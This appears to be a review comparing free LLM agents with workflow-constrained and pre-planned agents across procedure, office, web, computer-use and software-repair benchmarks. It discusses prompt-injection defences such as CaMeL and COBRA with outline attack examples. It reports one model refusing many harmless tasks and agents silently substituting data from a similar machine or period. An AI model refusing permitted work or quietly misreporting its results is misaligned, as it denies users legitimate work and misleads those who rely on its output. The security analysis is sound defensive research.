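The first bracket is the value of knowing the procedure, and the second is the value of enforcing it. The second is also the capability cost with its sign reversed, if the free agent used as the baseline is the informed one. That baseline is fairer because a developer who can write a workflow graph can also put its contents in a prompt.

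The subtraction works only if the arms are otherwise identical. If a validator tests the confined agent's code after each step, the free agents need the same validator as a tool, or the second bracket will include the benefit of testing. Researchers can also divide that bracket, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) does by separating a checklist, a directive and enforcement.

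*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation, partly tests the first bracket. Milsom wrote 12 tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do and gave each to a GPT-4o agent in two versions, one with a short brief and one with a detailed brief. One task is to find where the beneficiaries' percentages in a client database differ from those in the trust deed. Its short brief states the goal and names the sources. Its detailed brief lists five steps, specifies local copies of the files and an extra column for the differences, and ends with an explicit instruction to upload the result. No software made the agent follow the steps, so it was free in both versions.

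On this task the agent passed 25% of the graders' checkpoints with the short brief and 75% with the detailed one. Across all 12 tasks, it passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with the short brief and 34 with the detailed one, and the number of tasks on which it passed every checkpoint rose from two to four. With the detailed brief the agent took slightly more steps, 12.3 instead of 10.8, but the average cost of a run fell from about 14 to 12 cents.

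The average pass rate rose from about 57% to 82% on tasks that mainly involve finding data and calculating, but stayed at about 35% on the three tasks that involve messages, calendars or an issue tracker. The agent often had the right answer but could not get the chat program to send it, and more detailed instructions did not fix that. A working "send message" step might have fixed it, whether as part of a workflow or as a tool for the free agent.

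The sample was small, with twelve tasks and a single model. The detailed briefs described procedures, but they also included the file locations and the format the graders would accept. Milsom found that with the short briefs, the agent often failed because it could not reach the data, and it sometimes invented figures instead. Part of the gain therefore came from giving the agent the correct file path.

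Qiu and colleagues tried to measure how much other systems would gain from knowing the blueprint's rules. They wrote all 13 rules in ordinary language, added them to the prompts of three other systems, and ran all four systems on 100 travel tasks. ReAct scored 17.00, a code-writing agent called CodeAct 19.00, ATLAS 24.50 and the blueprint 37.20. Judging by the earlier pass rates, knowing the rules added about 6.5 points to the scores of both ReAct and ATLAS, but ATLAS still scored 12.7 points below the blueprint.

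That comparison assumes that the scores are pass rates. The paper defines the score as the average share of rules a plan satisfies, but by that measure the main results would put ReAct above 60, and Qiu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is for yes-or-no outcomes. The 12.7 points also reflect more than enforcement, because the blueprint still had its combined tools, its narrower prompts and a program that listed the restaurants already used in the plan, which a free agent could also have used.

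One of the same team's production workflows, which diagnoses servers that have run out of memory, shows how much can depend on the validators. It reads a memory snapshot and the server's logs in parallel, then checks that together they contain usable evidence before asking the model for a cause. When the team removed that check, the steps still ran in the right order, but the model received empty data and invented a memory leak.

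### Written procedures as a benchmark

Companies often already have written standard operating procedures (SOPs), and several benchmarks measure how well agents follow them. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,800 tasks in ten fields, from patient registration to the classification of dangerous goods. A language model drafted the procedures and experts checked them. To make some of them more like real company documents, the team then added outdated alternatives, irrelevant advice and tools that resemble the right one. Two kinds of free agent received the procedure as text and solved 27% and 48% of the tasks. When the tool list was much longer than necessary, they picked a wrong tool almost every time.

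Those results are from mid-2025, and later models do better, though a newer model doesn't always beat an older one on this benchmark. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites later results in which Claude 4 Opus solved 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 63.3%.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of a benchmark now called SOPBench, came close to comparing rules given as advice with rules enforced by code. Its 663 tasks concern services such as banking and healthcare, and each has conditions, for example that a customer must pass a knowledge test before booking a driving test. The agent reads the conditions as text, and a program applies the same conditions in code, but only to grade the agent. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only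 ones it attempted. Agents did worse when users tried to talk them out of a rule. If the program had also blocked forbidden actions, users could not have obtained them this way, but agents would still have failed when they wrongly refused permitted requests.

Schabert and Peters used SOP-Bench to run the missing comparison between giving a model the whole procedure in its prompt and giving it one step at a time. In the step-by-step condition, a server waits for the model to report a result before releasing the next step. The wording is identical in both conditions. A preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2 also included the original, less precise procedures. Schabert and Peters counted correct answers in two ways, the second of which requires that the agent called at least half of the tools the procedure prescribes for that case.

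| How the model received the procedure | Correct answers | Correct, with at least half the tools called |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original text, in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original text plus tool descriptions, in the prompt | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten text, in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten text, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewritten text specifies which tool to call with which parameters, the thresholds, and how to handle unusual cases. It also marks requirements with fixed keywords such as MUST and SHOULD, but in early trials the keywords alone made almost no difference. Rewriting raised the share of correct answers by 21.8 points. Releasing the steps one at a time then lowered it by 4.6 points, or by 0.6 points on the stricter count. The net gain of 17 points between the first and last rows therefore came entirely from clearer instructions, although someone comparing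 only those rows would have attributed it to the workflow.

The main experiment included 15,475 runs across 13 fields and four models. The three larger models were 2.5 to 4.7 points less accurate when they received the procedure one step at a time. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points on the stricter count. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model seeing only one step, which prevents it from looking ahead to a later branch or noticing a mistake in the procedure and working around it.

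The stricter count matters because free agents sometimes gave the right answer without following the procedure. In one field, checking whether a business is legitimate, between 31% and 49% of the free agents' correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure, depending on the model. A bank could not show a regulator those answers. When the procedure was released in steps, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. The larger models gave more correct answers when free, but much of that advantage disappears for a company that also has to prove the checks took place.

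Even the stepwise version did not guarantee complete checks. When runs had to use every expected tool to pass, instead of half of them, GLM 5 passed 87% of runs with the whole procedure and 84% with separate steps, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 89% to 83%. The server enforces the order in which the model sees the instructions, but it moves on when the model reports a result. According to *PolicyGuide*, other systems are stricter, such as FlowAgent, whose controllers can reject an invalid transition.

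Two details could have biased the experiment. Schabert and Peters found errors in their rewritten procedures by reading records from the stepwise runs, and did not search the other arm in the same way. Both arms used the corrected text, but the corrections may have suited the stepwise version better. They also left out a warehouse task because a faulty barcode tool made the prescribed procedure give the wrong answer in 41% of cases. With such a fault, an agent that follows the procedure scores worse than one that guesses.

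Earlier results favour enforcement more strongly. *SOP-Agent* (2025) turned customer-service procedures into decision graphs and reached 99.8% accuracy with GPT-4, while an unconstrained agent given the same procedures as bullet points had difficulty with the tasks. However, the paper cautions that the way the dataset was built biases performance comparisons.

Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*, tested the strictest form of enforcement, in which the model does not carry out the procedure itself. Their example is how a mobile network gives a phone an address. The network checks that the phone is authorised, looks for a permanent address, assigns a temporary one if there is none, and records the result. In three of their four set-ups, the model read these steps as text from its prompt, a database or the user's request, and called the tools itself. In the fourth,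 one tool ran the whole procedure, and the model only had to choose that tool and summarise the outcome.

The single tool was the fastest and most reliable of the four in 200 runs each. Most of its few errors came from a very small model that called the tool twice. The three larger models rarely made mistakes in any set-up, because the test case needed only three calls. In a separate test with procedures of up to 50 steps, all the models became less reliable as the procedure grew longer. Garigipati and colleagues counted any departure from the prescribed sequence as an error, even a harmless one, so the test measures how closely a model follows instructions more than how much useful work it does.

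Putting a whole procedure into one tool works for network addresses because a program can make every decision in it. For example, the program can look up whether a phone has a permanent address. A refund tool could check the parcel and the payment in the same way, but it would still have to call a model to compare the customer's reason with the returns policy.

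## Plans fixed before the agent sees its surroundings

The procedures tested so far came from people who already knew the work. For an unfamiliar task, there may be no such procedure, but a model can write one on the spot. The strictest form is a single-shot plan, where the model writes a program from the user's request alone and the agent must use it as written.

### A planner, an interpreter and a reader

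The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides an agent into a planner, an interpreter and a reader. The planner is a language model that turns the request into a Python-like program, which the interpreter, ordinary software, then runs. The reader is a second language model that extracts information from emails, files or web pages when the program calls it. The reader has no tools and cannot change the program, and the planner never receives the content the reader processes. This design is meant for security, since text in an email cannot add an action to a program that is already written.

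AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel, includes a request to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
text = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
bill = reader(text, fields = [recipient, amount])
if bill.complete:
    send_money(bill.recipient, bill.amount)
else:
    report("The bill does not contain enough information.")
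```

The interpreter opens the file and stores its text in a variable. The reader receives the text and returns the recipient, the amount and whether it found both. The program then sends the money or stops with an explanation. The bill therefore determines who gets paid, how much, and which branch runs, but it can lead only to a payment or an explanation.

Now suppose the bill states that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account number is on its website. An agent without a fixed program would visit the website. Here the program has no step for that, the reader has no browser, and the planner has already finished. The planner could have written a branch for such a notice only by guessing that one might appear. For some requests, the planner cannot even guess the steps. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example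 of a user who wants the agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. The necessary actions are in the email, so no program written beforehand can contain them.

### The cost on office tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measures how much work agents can still do under CaMeL and extends the design to teams of agents. In these teams, a coordinator delegates parts of a task to specialists, such as one for email and one for files. If the coordinator copies text from a web page into its instructions, the specialist's planner reads that text as part of its request, and planning is no longer separate from reading. The extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which cannot contain anything from a tool's output, and a set of variables, which the specialist's program can use but its planner cannot read.

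For the test, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools for AgentDojo's 97 tasks among two to four specialists. This did not make the tasks noticeably harder for free agents, which solved 71.7% of them on average after the division and 71.0% before it.

| Model | Free agents | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
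| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The row for Fable 5 covers only the 45 tasks that it did not refuse. It refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark, and with those included its score fell from 69.1% to 53.6% and 52.6%. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by between about 7 and 54 points, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from an average of 12.9% to zero. On a second benchmark, 112 tasks about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 points but Fable 5's by 21.

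Most of this loss was avoidable in principle. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to plan during the run, so a perfect planner should lose about 6 points at most. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with CaMeL in each agent, and GPT-4.1 lost 40. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to programs that lacked an action that only a tool's output showed to be necessary. A better planner could have anticipated many of those actions.

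Some of the mistakes happen only when an agent plans before seeing any results. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen any, so the team had to add a description of the output format to every tool. In other runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. A coordinator that read the reply might have noticed the substitution, but this one had already written its program, which used the wrong data.

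In one published run, the user asked the agents to look at two acquaintances' websites and send each of them feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, planning under multi-CaMeL, wrote the feedback into the program before either page had loaded. It complimented Dora on her site's "clean design and user-friendly interface", but Dora had written only two short sentences on the page, one of them giving her email address. The rest was an instruction planted for the security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a completed task. The design did not force this result, because the planner could have had the reader write the feedback from the text of the page. But a benchmark that checks only whether a message went out will understate the loss of capability.

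Li and colleagues built AgentDyn around two features that AgentDojo mostly lacks. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan based on something it finds, and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. Agents not confined to a predeclared plan solved 60% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53% with GPT-4o, 52% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% with Llama 3.3 70B. With CaMeL, none of the four models solved any tasks.

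Some of these surprises were predictable, since a planner that knows online shops could in theory write a branch for a login page. The tasks are also about twice as long as AgentDojo's, averaging 7.1 steps instead of 3.5. But the zero mainly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, just as the good results on AgentDojo reflect a set in which 94% of tasks can be planned in advance. The loss of capability in an actual office would depend on how many of its tasks can be planned in advance, which neither benchmark measures.

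### Websites with a complete list of operations

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, where an agent usually has to open a page to find out what it offers. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) nevertheless concludes that a program written in advance could handle every WebArena task, and that 81% of the tasks would not need a model during the run. Putting the best-rated headphones under $200 in a shopping cart, for instance, takes only a search, a filter and a sort. Summarising product reviews requires a model to read them, but no actions beyond those already in the program.

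This conclusion assumes that the planner has a complete list of the website's operations, with the inputs, outputs and effects of each. Few websites publish one. Chow and colleagues wrote such lists by hand for four WebArena sites and built an agent, Baya, to use them. The discussion forum's API had 16 operations, enough for a third of the forum's tasks, so the team wrote browser scripts for missing operations such as voting and replying. For each request, Baya writes a program and a set of tests that use made-up website responses before running the program on the real site.

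Baya solved 77.8% of 581 tasks. A free agent with a browser and the same information about the operations solved 66.7%, and one with only a browser solved 55.1%. Baya scored 11 points higher than the better free agent, so the capability cost was negative. Baya took almost four times as long per task, 327 seconds compared with 87.

The conditions favoured Baya in two respects. First, its planner can rewrite a failed program up to three times, so its plans are not strictly single-shot. For example, the documentation might list the quantity as optional when a customer adds a shirt to a wish list, while the website rejects requests without it. The planner would receive an error message that contains no content from the website, and then add the quantity. Such feedback could fix a payment that lacked a required field, but it could not supply an operation missing from the list. Second, the free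 agent had to take one action at a time, with a limit of 30 steps, while a program can go through a hundred pages of search results in one loop. A free agent that could write and run such loops might have closed some of the gap.

The hand-written lists were probably essential. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), which compares ways for web agents to plan, recommends planning completely in advance for uniform, rule-bound sites such as standard online shops, and step by step for changeable ones such as GitLab, where programmers store and manage code. But Baya solved about 93% of the GitLab tasks, judging by its published lead over another secure agent there. Baya planned in terms of GitLab's underlying operations, which may be predictable even if its pages are not.

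### A plan for an unseen screen

An agent that works a computer through its screen and mouse has no such list. It can click at a position, but what the click does depends on which window is open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adapts CaMeL to this setting. In its system, CaMeL-NOVA, the reader is a vision model that looks at screenshots. The planner is instructed to organise the program in rounds of observing, verifying and acting. The program obtains a description of the screen, has a model compare it with a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows the branch for the model's answer.

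One test task reads, in full, "Browse the natural products database." A browser is already open at drugs.com, a website about medicines, but the planner does not receive this information. GPT-5's plan therefore starts by checking whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop. It then deals with a possible cookie banner by trying four descriptions of the "accept" button, searching for each in both the screenshot and the page's underlying structure.

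If a website is open, the program looks for the site's own search box, enters "natural products database" and checks whether the results look relevant. If they don't, it searches the web. If the desktop is showing, it opens a browser first. It then handles cookies again and tries links to three databases that GPT-5 named in advance, followed by any other link that seems to lead to a natural products database. On the new page, it handles cookies a third time and looks for a "browse" or "explore" button, scrolling down up to three times. If a final look at the page suggests a suitable database, it marks the task as done, and otherwise as failed. The plan also contains a last check on whether the task is finished, but both branches of that check mark the task as done.

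The page the user wanted was on drugs.com, in a list of drug categories reached through a search result about drugs and medications. The plan does not spell out that route, so it could succeed only if the vision model accepted this rather unpromising result as a match for the plan's general description. Foerster and colleagues still present it as an example of a good plan. Their example of a poor plan, written by Gemini 3 Pro, has fewer branches and commits more firmly to other databases.

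They compared the size of such plans with those for AgentDojo, and also tested a version of their system without the special planning instructions:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic instructions | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's report | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

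A plan for a computer task had about eight times as many tool calls as an AgentDojo plan and nearly eleven times as many branches. Roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Chrome tasks needed the most branches, 52 on average, and tasks in the word processor LibreOffice Writer needed 23. The paths in the database plan mostly rejoin after each routine, so the number of paths doesn't double with every branch. In theory, that doubling makes complete plans unmanageable.

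The additional branches made plans succeed more often. On 60 tasks, plans made with the basic instructions succeeded on the first attempt 4 times, and CaMeL-NOVA's succeeded 25 times. Much of the improvement came from telling the planner about routines that recur in many tasks, such as closing cookie banners and recovering from failed clicks, so it did not have to work them out for each task.

### What "57% retained" measures

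The same paper's abstract reports that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure depends on how the team selected its tasks. The team first ran each model alone, as an unconstrained agent, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. They then tested CaMeL-NOVA, with the same model reading the screen, on the tasks that model had solved. Only the smallest model, UI-TARS, also went through the whole benchmark.

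| Tasks | Model reading the screen | First attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 60 that UI-TARS had solved alone | UI-TARS | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| 76 that OpenCUA had solved alone | OpenCUA | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| 109 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| All 339 that the benchmark can check | UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% (best of three) |

The 57% is the planned agent's best-of-five result on Claude's 109 tasks. The free agent scores 100% on these tasks by construction, in only one attempt. With one attempt each, the planned agent retained 28%.

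This lower figure is also an imperfect measure. Claude would probably fail some of the 109 tasks on a second attempt, so a baseline of 100% overstates the free agent's success rate. The selection also leaves out any task that a good plan could solve but Claude alone could not. On the other hand, the 15-step limit removed many long tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to plan. Claude solved 38% of the benchmark under that limit, compared with a published 58% at 50 steps.

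The results on the whole benchmark avoid the selection problem. UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks in one attempt without a plan, and slightly fewer, 51, in one attempt with a plan from a much stronger model. The best of three attempts with a plan solved 77. The paper's other headline figure, a 19% improvement for small models, compares that best-of-three result with the single attempt without a plan, and counts a further 30 tasks as successes for both.

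The best-of-five scores have the usual weaknesses of pass@k, which Foerster and colleagues call an upper bound. They also show that failures concentrate in certain tasks. If each attempt at each of Claude's 109 tasks had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 81% of the tasks, but they solved only 57%. Twenty attempts solved only about 73%.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen model. On the 60 tasks, the best-of-five score was between 65% and 68% whichever of three models read the screen. On a subset of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12, depending on which of nine planners wrote the programs. GPT-5 solved the most, 12, but only 3 of them on its first attempt. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 on its first attempt and 6 in total. Additional attempts helped GPT-5 more because its later plans differed more from its first.

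### The same model with and without a fixed plan

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, provide a better comparison. Their system, COBRA, also commits to a branching program in advance, and adds limits on what each branch may do. In two of its configurations, one model both writes the plan and reads the screen, and the free agent uses that model too. Both kinds of agent had up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks, with at most 20 steps per attempt. Sonnet-5 solved 51.0% as a free agent and 38.8% with a fixed plan. Kimi-k2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. The capability cost was therefore 12 points for the stronger model and 17 for the weaker one, but it varied enormously between applications:

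| Application | Tasks | Sonnet-5, free | Sonnet-5, fixed plan | Capability cost, Sonnet-5 | Capability cost, kimi-k2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 74% | 30% | 45 | 32 |
| Several applications | 93 | 37% | 17% | 19 | 12 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 57% | 38% | 19 | 30 |
| Chrome | 46 | 43% | 33% | 11 | 26 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 23 | 65% | 57% | 9 | 22 |
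| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 60% | 53% | 7 | 40 |
| Operating system | 24 | 71% | 67% | 4 | 0 |
| VLC (video player) | 17 | 24% | 35% | −12 | 6 |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 61% | 78% | −17 | −9 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 35% | 62% | −27 | −8 |

Nearly all of Sonnet-5's net loss comes from spreadsheet tasks and tasks that involve several applications. On the other 221 tasks, it solved 115 as a free agent and 110 with a fixed plan, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Kimi-k2.5 lost 15 percentage points on the same tasks, so a weaker planner has trouble with a wider range of work.

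Spreadsheet tasks are probably hard to plan because they depend on what is in the file. To fill in a column, an agent needs information about where the data starts, what the headings mean and whether the last formula gave a sensible result. A program can have the reader report each of these facts, but only if the planner included that step and prepared for the possible answers. Foerster and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their basic instructions produced plans that could change a font size or install a browser extension but failed on tasks with many dependent edits. In a task that involves several applications, the screen can differ from the plan at more points. VS Code's settings, by contrast, are much the same on every computer, and a planner may have learned them in training.

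Infeasible tasks may explain the gains in GIMP, VS Code and VLC. Foerster and colleagues identify 30 tasks that OSWorld classes as infeasible, including ten in GIMP, five in VS Code and three in VLC. COBRA's test has as many tasks in each of these applications as OSWorld does, so it probably includes the infeasible ones. If the grader gives credit for reporting that an infeasible task cannot be done, a program that marks a task as failed whenever its final check fails would get that credit without having detected that the task was infeasible, while a free agent that kept trying would not. The planned agent's lead with Sonnet-5 was seven tasks in GIMP, four in VS Code and two in VLC, so the infeasible tasks could account for all of it. They could also have raised its operating system results, since five of those 24 tasks are infeasible.

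The agents may also have had different tools. COBRA, the planned agent, could use MCP, a standard through which applications offer named operations to agents, and used it on 216 of the 361 tasks with Sonnet-5. The free agents had no MCP tools in the same paper's security tests. If they had none here either, COBRA had an advantage, and the true loss of capability from planning is more than 12 points.

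COBRA's additional limits seem to reduce capability only slightly. In the security tests, they stopped every attack but wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs. Zingrillo and colleagues report that COBRA retained 97% of the earlier planned agent's success on harmless tasks. That percentage doesn't measure the loss relative to a free agent, which comes mostly from planning without seeing the screen.

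### Stronger planners and merged plans

COBRA also has a configuration that beats its free baseline. With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, it solved 36.8% of the 361 tasks, while UI-TARS alone solved 23.5%. This is a reasonable way to improve a small model, since GPT-5 runs only at the start and UI-TARS can run on local hardware. But it is not a fair test of fixed plans, because only the configuration with a fixed plan has GPT-5's knowledge. A fair test would either let GPT-5 guide the free agent step by step or make UI-TARS write its own plans. Zingrillo and colleagues tried the second option on 20 tasks. UI-TARS solved 4 as a free agent and 2 with its own plans. OpenCUA-32B, a larger screen model, fell from 6 to 1.

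A better screen model also gains less from GPT-5's plans. The plans raised the success rate of the small version of OpenCUA from 23.8% to 32.4%, but raised the large version's only from 30.7% to 33.2%. The large version did worse with plans in Chrome, Calc and Thunderbird, presumably because they ruled out approaches it would have found itself.

Since different plans often succeed on different tasks, Zingrillo and colleagues also tried merging plans before the run, which they call fused planning. GPT-5 writes five plans for the same request: one favors MCP tools, one avoids them, one follows the usual menus, one first checks whether the task is feasible, and one verifies progress after every step. In a final call, the planner combines the five into one program with alternative routes, still without seeing the screen.

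With ordinary plans, the combination of GPT-5 and UI-TARS solved 78 tasks on the first attempt and another 55 on the second to fifth. With merged plans, it solved all 78 on the first attempt, along with 27 of the other 55, which raised first-attempt success from 21.6% to 29.1%. Among the tasks that had needed more than one attempt, it now solved 6 of 8 in GIMP and 5 of 7 in the operating system on the first attempt, but only 1 of 6 that involved several applications.

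In this test, a merged plan cost $0.59 per task and solved 105 tasks, while ordinary plans cost $0.33 per task including retries and eventually solved 133. Retrying is therefore better when failed attempts are harmless and easy to recognise. Otherwise, as with a refund, a merged plan is more useful.

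## Whether stronger models need the workflow less

GPT-5's plans helped a small screen model more than a large one. When Schabert and Peters gave four models company procedures one step at a time, only the smallest benefited. Results like these suggest that, as a rule of thumb, workflows help weak models and hold back strong ones.

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and recovers from more surprises, so it should gain less from a workflow graph that someone else wrote, and lose more by being confined to it. But a stronger model also foresees more when it writes the graph itself, which may be why the stronger model in the COBRA experiment lost less to a fixed plan than the weaker one did.

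Software repair offers the longest record for testing the rule, because researchers have tried both arrangements there since 2024.

### The pipeline that beat the loop

The SWE-bench benchmark gives an agent a problem report from a real software project and the project's code. The agent has to write a patch, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether it works.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 Turbo work on these problems in a free loop. The model had commands designed for language models, such as a search that returns at most 50 results and an editor that rejects edits with syntax errors. It solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained problems, compared with 11.0% when it used an ordinary Linux shell. It solved only 2.7% when it was given the most relevant files and had to write the patch in one go.

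A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed the loop. Their system takes every problem through the same three phases:

- **Localisation.** The model reads a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, and a text search adds others. It then narrows these down to functions, and finally to the places that need editing.
- **Repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches for those places.
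- **Validation.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Software runs them along with the project's existing tests, filters the patches by the results, and submits the most common patch among those left.

Agentless, a fixed pipeline, solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o at $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per problem, so the fixed pipeline scored 13.7 percentage points higher.

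Xia and colleagues argued that free agents misuse complicated tools, get confused by too many possible actions, and let one wrong step distort all later ones. They attributed these problems to the limited abilities of models at the time, which implies that the pipeline's advantage might not last.

The pipeline's fixed order was also only part of the difference, because Agentless could choose among 40 patches. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that searched the code step by step with specialised tools, solved 30.7% with GPT-4o, only four problems fewer than Agentless. The pipeline's testing step was weak. It produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests showed the bug as resolved when the correct fix was applied.

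### The same models in both arrangements

Later results allow a few more comparisons. Except for GPT-4o's, these scores are from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have checked:

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Free agent | Capability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (SWE-bench Lite) | 32.0% | 18.3% | −14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 50.8% | about 49% | about −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.6% | 44.6% | −13 |
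| Kimi-Dev, one patch and one test | 48.0% | 48.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14 |

Most of the pipeline scores come from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Kimi K2's pipeline score comes from LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentless)*, and DeepSeek's score as a free agent comes from vpssos' *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*.

The table does not support a simple link between a model's strength and its need for the pipeline. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging by their pipeline scores, but did much worse without the pipeline. Its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 66.0% as a free agent. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* notes that the architecture and number of parameters had not changed. DeepSeek attributes the new model's improvement in tool use and multi-step tasks to additional training.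 So a model's ability to do without the pipeline seems to depend heavily on whether it was trained to work in a loop.

These comparisons are rough because the workflows and free agents differ in more than structure. DeepSeek ran its free agents in an internal framework. Kimi-Dev's pipeline score rises from 48.0% to 60.4% when it writes 40 patches and 40 tests instead of one of each, but the gain comes from extra attempts and better selection, which a free agent could also use. With one patch, Kimi-Dev's pipeline and free agent score almost the same, although the free agent had extra training on 5,000 recorded agent runs.

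### Practice in a loop

The pipeline did well for a while because it was easier to train models for it. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to success more likely. Each phase of a pipeline produces a single answer that a test can mark right or wrong. In a loop, the model may take dozens of actions before the whole run receives one mark, so it is hard to tell which actions deserved credit. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that training models in a loop often became unstable.

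One common method, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt $i$ receives the score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of ten attempts pass the tests, each success scores about 2 and each failure about −0.5. The training then makes everything in the successful runs more likely, including steps such as rerunning a test after a failed fix. A model can learn to recover in this way, but only if its training lets it make a mistake and carry on.

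Pipelines can still be useful in training. Yang, Wang and colleagues first taught Kimi-Dev to find faulty files, write patches and write tests as separate skills, and found that these skills carried over to the loop. Developers of small models also kept the pipeline for longer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified pipeline so that the model can spend more of its reasoning on the repair instead of planning actions or operating tools. Its 14-billion-parameter model solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Wizwand's *Code Evaluation on SWE Verified Agentless*, compared with 27.4% for Qwen3 14B in the same kind of pipeline.

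### One tool and no pipeline

By 2026, strong models needed very little structure to solve these problems. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) tested more than 80 models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal free loop with a command line as its only tool:

| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 |
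| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.0% | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |

The loop hardly changed, so the 43-point rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 5 is due to the models and their training. The gain was largest on long problems. On the 42 that would take a person one to four hours, success rose from 14% to 90%. Small models such as Qwen 3.8 27B improved too. Vals AI retired the benchmark in September 2026 because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score.

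More elaborate software around the loop did not raise scores either. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of problems in the minimal loop and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in the minimal loop and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But the products cost only a third to a half as much per problem as the minimal loop, so the extra software may still be worthwhile.

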